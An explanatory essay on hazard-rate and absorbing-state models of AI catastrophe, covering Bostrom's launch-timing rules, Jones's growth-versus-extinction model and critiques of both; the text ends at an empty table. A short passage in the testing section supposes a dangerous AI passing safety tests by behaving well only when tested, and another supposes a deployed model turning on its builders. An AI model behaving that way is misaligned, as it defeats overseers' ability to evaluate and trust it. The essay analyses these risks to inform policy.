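# Modeling AI catastrophe as an absorbing state: one-shot risk and ongoing hazard rates

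## Absorbing states, hazard rates and cumulative risk

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. Death is the usual example for a single person. Economists and philosophers who model the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) treat human extinction, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as an absorbing state. They use the models to compare policies, especially slowing AI development, by calculating how each one changes the chance that humanity ends up in that state.

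Some models concentrate the danger in a single event, such as the launch of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Others spread it over time, with some chance of catastrophe in every month or year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Without treatment, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and this risk accumulates. A bypass operation carries a much larger risk, but the patient runs it only once. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to the operation, and the ordinary mortality of people now alive to the disease. Other modellers think the risk from AI itself is at least partly ongoing, like the risk from the disease, and much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from this difference.

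### Two states, then three

The simplest model has two states, normal and catastrophe. Suppose that each year a world in the normal state has a 1 percent chance of moving to catastrophe, and that it can never return. The probability of still being in the normal state after n years is then 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. Over an unlimited future, the world therefore reaches catastrophe with certainty. The same would be true if the yearly chance were one in a million, though it would take longer on average.

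The model can also include a third state, "permanently safe", which is absorbing too. Suppose that each year the world moves from the normal state to catastrophe with probability 1 percent and to permanent safety with probability 4 percent. It will eventually leave the normal state, and the probability that it leaves for catastrophe is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. In general, the probability of ever reaching catastrophe is c/(c + s), where c is the yearly chance of catastrophe and s is the yearly chance of reaching safety.

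A one-shot model is the extreme case in which the world leaves the normal state all at once, at the launch, moving to catastrophe with probability p and to permanent safety with probability 1 − p. Anyone who puts the total risk from AI at 20 percent because the launch carries a 20 percent risk has therefore assumed this third state, permanent safety, even if they don't say so. A pure hazard model, in which the risk recurs, has no such state. Whether a real transition to advanced AI would ever lead to permanent safety is a separate and contested question.

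In Bostrom's safe state, which follows a successful launch, AI no longer poses a risk of killing everyone. People still die, at roughly the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Bostrom also concedes that launch may be a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single moment, but expects the reasoning to still apply.

The definition of the catastrophe state also varies between authors. In Bostrom's simplest model it is immediate universal death. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) counts extinction together with any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The mathematics is the same under each definition, as long as the state is permanent, but the probabilities depend on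 which one is used, because a loss of control might be considerably more likely than extinction.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Because of this condition, a hazard of 1 percent a year removes 1 percent of the remaining probability of survival, so the amount removed gets slightly smaller each year.

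Let Q(t) be the probability of surviving to time t. Over a very short interval dt, a world that has survived so far meets catastrophe with probability λ dt, so

Q(t + dt) = Q(t) × (1 − λ dt).

The rate of change of Q is therefore −λQ. Divide both sides by Q, and the left side becomes the rate of change of ln Q, the natural logarithm of Q. So ln Q falls by λ per unit of time. At time 0 survival is certain, Q is 1 and ln Q is 0. Adding up all the later falls gives ln Q = −H, where H is the cumulative hazard: the hazard rate summed over time, or in calculus its integral. Hence

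probability of survival = e^(−H)

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

The derivation also holds when λ varies over time, and the final probability depends only on the area under λ's curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this area "cumulative risk". It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

| Hazard rate | Period | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 1 year | 0.12 | 11% |
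| 1% a year | 40 years | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.1% a year | 100 years | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 1.00 | 63% |
| 7.7% a month (average) | 18 months | 1.386 | 75% |

The 40-year case comes from work by the economist Charles Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs economic growth against existential risk, and SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, illustrates the model with a 1 percent chance each year that AI ends the world. Forty years at 1 percent looks like 40 percent. The answer is 33, because the later years threaten only the worlds that got through the earlier ones. (Compounding once a year, as in the two-state example, also gives 33 percent. The continuous formula and the yearly one part company only when the rates are large.)

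Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard rate in their simulation at roughly 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10 percent over a century, which many people would call tolerable, and 63 percent over a millennium.

Gan works in the other direction, from a probability to a hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during a full-speed "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Setting e^(−H) equal to the 25 percent chance of survival gives H = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The group expects the takeoff to last 18 months, so the average hazard is about 7.7 percent a month, rather than the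 4.2 percent obtained by dividing 75 by 18.

Because of this conversion, a precaution that halves the hazard in every month of the takeoff reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than half. If the cumulative hazard H falls from 1.386 to 0.693, the probability falls from 75 percent to 50 percent, and a second halving brings it to 29 percent. At low risk, halving the hazard nearly halves the probability. For example, halving a cumulative hazard of 0.02 lowers the probability from about 2 percent to about 1 percent.

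A one-shot risk can also be expressed as cumulative hazard, H. A launch with risk p adds −ln(1 − p) to H, so a 10 percent risk adds 0.105, about the same as a century at 0.1 percent a year. Modellers prefer to use H because, unlike probabilities, cumulative hazards from different periods and sources can be added together.

### Why the total has to be finite

Over an unlimited future, the probability of never meeting catastrophe is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over all future time. This probability is positive if H is finite and zero if H is infinite. A small hazard rate is therefore not enough for long-run survival, nor is one that keeps falling, because either can still add up to an infinite total.

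Take a hazard that stands at 1 percent a year in year 10 and compare three futures. In one it never changes. In another it falls in proportion to 1/t, so that it is 0.1 percent in year 100. In the last it falls in proportion to 1/t², so that by year 100 it is down to 0.01 percent. Counting from year 10, the chance that catastrophe has happened is:

| Hazard | By year 100 | By year 1,000 | By year 1,000,000 | Ever |
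|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Falling like 1/t | 21% | 37% | 68% | 100% |
| Falling like 1/t² | 9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

For the constant hazard, H grows linearly. For 1/t, it grows like the logarithm of time, slowly but without limit. For 1/t², the sum over all future years is 0.1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general rule that a hazard falling like t^(−κ) has a finite total only if κ is greater than 1. A hazard that shrinks by a steady percentage also has a finite total. If it starts at 1 percent a year and declines at a rate of 5 percent a year, the total is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe ever happening is 18 percent.

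Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is, roughly, on course to become ever safer. A hazard model can therefore omit the "permanently safe" state and have the world approach safety gradually, provided it does so fast enough.

In this result, "certain" means certain over infinite time. At a constant hazard λ, the average wait for catastrophe is 1/λ, which is 100 years at 1 percent a year and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent. In the 1/t future above, nearly a third of worlds have still avoided catastrophe after a million years. Readers concerned with the next few centuries can learn more from the first columns of the table than from the last. AI policy also cannot remove natural risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural events such as asteroid impacts threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below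 one in 870,000 per year. If that hazard is constant, its total over infinite time is infinite, so "survival" in their model means avoiding human-caused catastrophes until a natural one occurs.

### Risk from staying and risk from moving

So far the hazard has been a function of time alone. To be useful for policy, a model must also include what produces the hazard, and the usual starting point is Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accrues with the time spent at a given level of technology, while step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes from advancing to a new level. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes that there are earlier traces of it.

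Gan illustrates state risk and step risk with a mountain climb. State risk is the danger of each day spent high up, whether or not the climber moves. Step risk is the danger of covering each stretch of the climb, whatever the climber's pace. The expedition's cumulative hazard is the danger per day at each height times the days spent there, plus the danger per metre times the metres climbed. Only the first term depends on time, so the pace of development affects the two kinds of risk differently.

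A one-shot risk is a step risk in a model with a single step. Jones has also modelled technological development as Russian roulette, with a long series of risky steps. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few fatal ones.

The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. It also observes that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks tend to be step risks, and infers that most of the danger comes from transitions, since human-made risks are much larger. That inference looks weak, because nuclear arsenals are human-made and threaten the world every year they exist. Gan classifies AI as both a step risk and a state risk. In Gan's view, training a stronger model is a step risk because the new model's properties are unknown. But a deployed model could also turn on the people who built it in any month it remains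 in use, so some of the risk continues even when nobody is building anything new.

Models also need a hazard rate for stagnation, and modellers have often set it to zero. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, even though risky technologies may already exist. Bostrom's assessment of the risk of waiting has depended on whose survival he considers. *Superintelligence* was about the survival of humanity, and according to *Superintelligence 27*, reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom judged the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The 2026 paper considers the people now alive, so the absorbing state is an individual's death rather than human extinction. These people have on average some 40 years left,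 which gives a background hazard of around 2.5 percent a year. This is far above most estimates of the yearly risk of extinction because it consists of ordinary deaths.

### Hazard as a discount rate

Economists compare present and future benefits with a discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives. A hazard rate has the same effect because people enjoy the benefits of year t only if they survive until then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore multiply the value of each future moment by two factors, e^(−ρt) for ordinary discounting at rate ρ and e^(−H) for the probability of surviving to time t. With a constant hazard rate λ, H equals λt and the product of the two factors is e^(−(ρ + λ)t), so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate.

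If the discount rate ρ is 2 percent a year, a benefit 50 years away has 37 percent of the weight of the same benefit today. Adding an extinction hazard λ of 1 percent a year lowers that to 22 percent. An endless stream of equal yearly benefits is worth 1/(ρ + λ) times one year's benefit, so the same hazard cuts the stream's value from 50 times the yearly benefit to about 33.

These sums also show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about how much to pay to reduce it. If ρ, the rate at which someone discounts the future only because it is later, is 2 percent, cutting the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent raises the value of the stream from 33 years' worth to about 48, a gain of less than half. If ρ is zero, the same policy raises the value tenfold, from 100 years' worth to 1,000.

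λ differs from ρ, though, in that a society can act on its hazard rate, while its impatience is usually taken as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include any natural, unavoidable extinction risk in ρ but treat human-made risk separately, because policy can change it. If the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough, the discounting it causes levels off, and the weight on the very distant future approaches the probability of long-run survival rather than zero.

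This way of modeling catastrophe is about fifty years old and comes from environmental economics. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces a society's consumption to zero. Cropper distinguished temporary catastrophes, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, from irreversible ones, such as accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute, and observed that an irreversible catastrophe amounts to cutting short the planner's horizon, which makes it an absorbing state. In Clarke and Reed (1994), *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, the risk of irreversible collapse depends on something people control, the concentration of pollution, and never falls as that concentration rises.

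The AI models have much the same structure, with AI capability in place of pollution. One difference is that pollution can disperse if people stop adding to it, whereas technology in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model only advances, and the hazard can fall only if later technology is safer on balance. Gan, who names both environmental papers as forerunners, adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which scales the hazard down. A laboratory has to build this knowledge with the same computing power that it uses to make its models more capable.

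## One gamble at launch, and how long to wait before taking it

The simplest decision in a one-shot model is whether to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom starts there, and judges the choice by the life expectancy of people now alive. Never launching leaves them their remaining 40 years or so, while launching kills them all with probability p and otherwise gives them about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

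(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a risk of exactly 97 percent the average comes to 42 years, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than the 40 years people already expect.

The general rule allows for differences in the quality of life too. With a constant yearly chance of death m, life expectancy is 1/m years. Write m0 for mortality before launch and m1 for mortality after a successful one, and weight each year of life by its quality, q0 before launch and q1 after. Never launching is then worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − p) × q1/m1, so launching comes out ahead if

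p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The number of years added matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Because of this arithmetic, Bostrom disagrees with writers who compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette loses nothing, but a world that forgoes superintelligence still has the diseases and other causes of death that kill 170,000 people a day. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He therefore prefers to compare the decision to a heart patient's choice about whether to have an operation.

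But a patient can usually postpone an operation, and might benefit from waiting if surgeons are getting better. When delay is possible, the acceptable risk is far below 97 percent.

### The waiting rule

Suppose that a launch today carries risk p0, and that safety research lowers this risk at a rate k, so that a launch after t years carries risk p0·e^(−kt). Meanwhile the background hazard m continues, and the probability of surviving the wait is e^(−mt). Ignore for now the value of the years spent waiting, and count only the chance of reaching the world after a successful launch. The best launch date is the one that maximizes

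e^(−mt) × (1 − p0·e^(−kt)).

Consider a short further delay dt, at a moment when the launch risk has fallen to p. The delay lowers the launch risk by k × p × dt. It also brings a chance m × dt of dying first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m × (1 − p) × dt. Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They are equal when kp = m(1 − p), or

p = m/(m + k).

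The rule is to wait until the launch risk has fallen to m/(m + k) and then launch. The starting risk p0 affects how long this takes but not the risk at which to launch.

Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and k is 10 percent a year. For an average person now alive, the background hazard m is 2.5 percent a year, so the launch threshold is 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. The risk falls from 50 to 20 percent in about 9 years. If the only background hazard that counts is an existential catastrophe from a cause other than AI, at 0.1 percent a year, the threshold becomes 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, and the wait is about 39 years.

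| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive reaches a successful launch (m = 2.5%) | Chance that humanity does (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Two people who agree on every fact about AI in this example could still disagree by 30 years about when to launch, because they count different deaths as the background hazard. For the average person now alive, waiting 39 years is worse than launching today with a 50% chance of catastrophe. But launching after 9 years instead of 39 lowers humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points.

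The last column follows an earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board. Bostrom draws no sharp line between it and superintelligence.) The model maximizes the chance that humanity ends up with a superintelligence that shares its goals. In the general version, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch equals the background hazard rate. If the background hazard is m and launch risk falls exponentially at rate k, this means launching when the risk reaches m/(m + k). With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falling by 10 percent a year, Binder also gets a threshold of about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

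Binder points out that a constant background hazard always justifies launching eventually, however dangerous the launch, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out. A government that cares mainly about its own survival might put its chance of being destroyed in a war at 1 percent a year. With the same k, it would launch once the launch risk fell to 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait for 1 percent. If someone published a safety technique that cut the launch risk from 15 percent to 8, the government would launch, and the technique might increase the total risk.

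Background hazards also differ between individuals. Someone with 10 years left to live has an m of about 10 percent, and in the example above should accept a launch today at 50 percent risk. Someone with 60 years left should wait more than 12 years, until the risk has fallen to 14 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old or ill have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, as do people whose lives are going badly, since they have less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

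The rule works only if a successful launch ends the danger from AI for good, which Binder also assumes. In Jones's models, the danger recurs every year that AI runs.

### Bostrom's delay tables

Bostrom's own calculation counts the years of life before the launch as well, and gives life after it a finite length. This changes the threshold only slightly, to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k), because 1,400 years is so much longer than any of the likely waits. In Bostrom's tables, "10 percent a year" means that each year's launch risk is 90 percent of the year before's, which makes k about 10.5 percent. These are some of the best waiting times:

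| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
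| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year. A reader who re-ran the model got 31.4, which is what the formula gives.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. Suppose the risk starts at 80 percent. If research lowers it by only 0.1 percent a year, the launch threshold is 93 percent. The risk is already below that, and many people would die during a delay that barely improved safety. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is much stricter, about 3 percent, but the risk reaches it in under five years. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress, where each year of research is worth waiting for but the risk takes decades to reach the threshold.

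Much of the table changes if people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and today's 40 years are worth about 18. The now-or-never threshold drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the wait is 142 years. Bostrom's claim that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is high holds when safety progress is at least 10 percent a year, but when progress is slower, an ordinary discount rate is enough to produce them.

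A better life after launch shortens the wait. If it is twice as good, again with 3 percent discounting, the 29-year wait disappears, and the wait with risk falling by 10 percent a year drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. But Bostrom shows that even for an infinitely valuable future, the threshold can't rise above (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + k), where ρ is the discount rate. This is the waiting rule with the discount rate added to the background hazard. In the example it comes to 34 percent, so a person facing a 50 percent risk should still wait three and a half years.

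Bostrom also considers people who would value an extra decade less if they already had centuries ahead of them. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Following research on how people value length of life, Bostrom uses a utility function with moderate curvature over years of life rather than consumption. In the case just described, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is 21 percent. If safety progress is slower, with the risk starting at 80 percent and falling by 1 percent a year, the best plan is to wait 32 years and launch at a risk of 58 percent.

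### Pausing once the system exists

A constant rate of safety progress is probably the least realistic assumption in these tables. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

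In one of his scenarios, launch risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI-capable systems appear, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for five more years, and at 2 percent from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, then takes another 24 years to fall by the same proportion again.

If such systems existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These are exactly the times at which Bostrom assumed progress slows. When the rate of progress k drops, the threshold m/(m + k) rises sharply, and a risk that was worth reducing the day before becomes worth taking. The model therefore gives little support to any particular length of pause, because the lengths mostly repeat the slowdown times it assumes. It gives stronger support to pausing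 late rather than early, if safety research goes much faster once the real system exists.

The same assumption can justify speeding up AI development. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, and that launch risk is 50 percent now and falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, which lowers the risk to about 16 percent. If developers could bring AGI forward as far as they liked, the best plan would be to build it at once and launch after the same 1.3-year pause, 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. The risk at launch would then be about 26 percent. In the model, people now alive do better with the earlier launch because fewer of them die waiting, but the chance of human extinction is 10 percentage points higher.

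The best length of pause also depends on the background hazard. Bostrom reruns the scenarios assuming that when AGI-capable systems appear, ordinary mortality suddenly drops to the level expected after a successful launch. If AGI were available now with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18, and to almost 34 at a lower discount rate of 1.5 percent. If mortality doubled instead, for instance because weaker AI systems had made bioweapons easier to build, the pause would shrink to 2.6 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better, because new medicines need years of trials before they affect death rates.

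### Launching on the results of tests

The decision-maker knows the launch risk in all of these calculations, but Bostrom makes it unknown in another version. When AGI-capable systems appear, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by a further fifth, and a system whose current risk is r fails the test with probability r. After each result, the developers update their estimate by Bayes' rule and decide whether to launch or keep working.

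A single test of this kind provides a lot of information. If AGI-capable systems existed now, the average risk would start at 50 percent and fall to 40 percent by the first test. A pass would lower the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 64 percent. The developers therefore can't set a launch date in advance, and need a policy for what to do after each possible sequence of results.

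Bostrom computes the best policy numerically and compares it with the best fixed pause. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6. In a scenario with faster safety progress in the middle years, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises from 15.4 percent to 16.9. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but by at most 4 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests have no value unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

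In these tests, a dangerous system also cannot pass by behaving well only while it is being tested. A system that could recognize a test might pass however dangerous it was, and repeated passes would then be weak evidence that launching was safe.

### Whose survival should count

Most critics of the paper object to its standard of value rather than its mathematics. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. This surprised many readers because his earlier writing had helped persuade people that humanity's survival matters mostly for the sake of the vast number of people who could live in the future.

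Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people don't value their lives in this way. He thinks that people asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000 would be more likely to question the asker's sanity than to answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Jan Kulveit made a related objection on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper. Kulveit argues that a count of quality-adjusted years omits some of what existing people want, such as for their children to live happily and for the world not to end.

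Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth knowing what it implies by itself. A grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel. That answers only part of Kulveit's point, because there is no opposing wish to cancel a wish for humanity to continue.

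Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the choice of ethical framework already determines the answer. If only existing people count, and only AI can save them from death, then of course they should gamble. Bostrom countered that governments act much more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

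The reader who found the misprint in Bostrom's table had been using the basic model to test how much longer people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the launch risk from about 19 percent at 8 months to 6 percent. Every launch in the table was delayed by at least four years, or by at least 28 if people were willing to give up half of their life expectancy.

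Life expectancy barely changes over a wide range of launch dates, while the risk of extinction changes a great deal, so even a small weight on humanity's future can outweigh the case for an early launch. This seems to me the most damaging result for anyone who uses the tables to argue for speed.

The same reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the now-or-never rule treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. The reader argues that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, since it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, and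 that it would be "highly misleading" to read it as showing that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that people may object to killing a random part of the population for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance, and may care about how unequal the outcomes are.

The model does eventually lead to a launch, although the reader also suspected that it never could. If it gives a three-year wait today, it will give a two-year wait next year, even if people then still have 40 years left on average, because next year's calculation starts from a lower launch risk. Bostrom does see a danger of endless postponement, but he attributes it to psychology and politics. People tend to put off frightening events when the day arrives, and each new generation of decision-makers may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

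Other commenters questioned the background hazard. If medicine could extend life greatly without superintelligence, or if cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) worked, far fewer lives would be lost during the wait. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify launching later, though he noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. His tables show what happens if mortality falls, but he never estimates how likely that is, which is a serious gap because the answer depends heavily on m.

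### From the model to policy

An operation endangers only the patient, who consents to it. Haggstrom thinks a launch would need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that one can analyze a patient's options without claiming the right to choose for the patient.

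Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that readers will take as a case for rushing ahead, while leaving himself able to reply, if challenged, that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Haggstrom fears that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify what they already want to do. Some early coverage supports the worry about how people would read it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the paper with a headline saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", though the line beneath mentioned that a pause might make sense near the end.

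Bostrom cautions in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military programs, or become a permanent ban. On the forum he said that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious approach.

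Bostrom considers it a relatively attractive way to pause if the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months. In his scenarios with a starting risk of 50 percent or more, most pauses last over a year, longer than one company could pause without its rivals' agreement.

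## Yearly risk for as long as AI runs

If AI remains dangerous after a successful launch, someone has to decide how long to run it. In the simple model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones has a planner run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces a constant hazard rate λ of extinction. If humanity survives until the planner switches it off, the danger ends and consumption stays forever at the level it has reached. The model therefore has a permanently safe state, which the planner can enter at any time by giving up further growth.

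Write c for consumption, which starts at c0. After T years,

c = c0 × e^(gT)

probability of survival = e^(−λT).

Let u(c) be the value, or utility, of living for a year at consumption c, and count death as zero. The planner picks T to maximize e^(−λT) × u(c). Running AI for longer brings a chance λ per year of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c per year, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should carry on until the loss equals the gain, which happens when

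v(c) = g/λ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. A typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about 6 times average annual consumption of about $40,000. The population size and the discount rate cancel out of the rule. Doubling both g and λ halves the length of the run but leaves the total risk unchanged.

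### A one-in-three chance of extinction

In Jones's main example, the growth rate g is 10 percent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. The hazard λ is 1 percent a year, a figure Jones calls "completely made up". The ratio g/λ is 10, so AI should run until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption instead of 6.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, then u(c) = 6 + ln c, and v(c) equals u(c). For v to rise from 6 to 10, ln c must rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, by which time the probability of extinction is 33 percent. For comparison, American income per person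 has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

The planner gains less from this gamble than the 55-fold income suggests. Survivors get 10 units of utility a year instead of 6, but the chance of survival is 67 percent, so expected utility rises by only 12 percent, to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would give an expected 6.55 units with an 18 percent risk of extinction, so the planner would get nearly four-fifths of the gain with about half the risk. A planner with even a modest extra reason to avoid extinction could therefore stop much earlier while giving up little expected utility.

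The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2 percent a year, g/λ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner should never switch AI on. Jones's rule gives these results for lower risks and higher curvature:

| Curvature of utility | Yearly risk | Years AI runs | Growth in income | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 1 | 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million-fold | 50% |
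| γ = 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 2 | 0.5% | 11 | 3-fold | 5% |
| γ = 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| γ = 3 | 0.5% | 5.7 | 78% | 3% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts more total risk when AI is safer per year. If the yearly risk falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the planner runs AI for so much longer that the chance of extinction rises from 33 to 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. People with a million times today's income seem unlikely to keep risking extinction to get richer, which counts against using logarithmic utility for such large changes in income.

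At γ = 2, by contrast, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better. The value of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent, and the planner stops then.

The yearly risk people would accept also falls as their income rises. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8 percent. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones expects poorer countries to be more willing to accept the risk for this reason, and adds that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

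### Infinite growth and longer lives

Jones's other model offers a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-shot risk p of killing everyone at once, and the survivors enjoy faster growth and perhaps lower mortality. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. These are the highest risks that the planner should accept:

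| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
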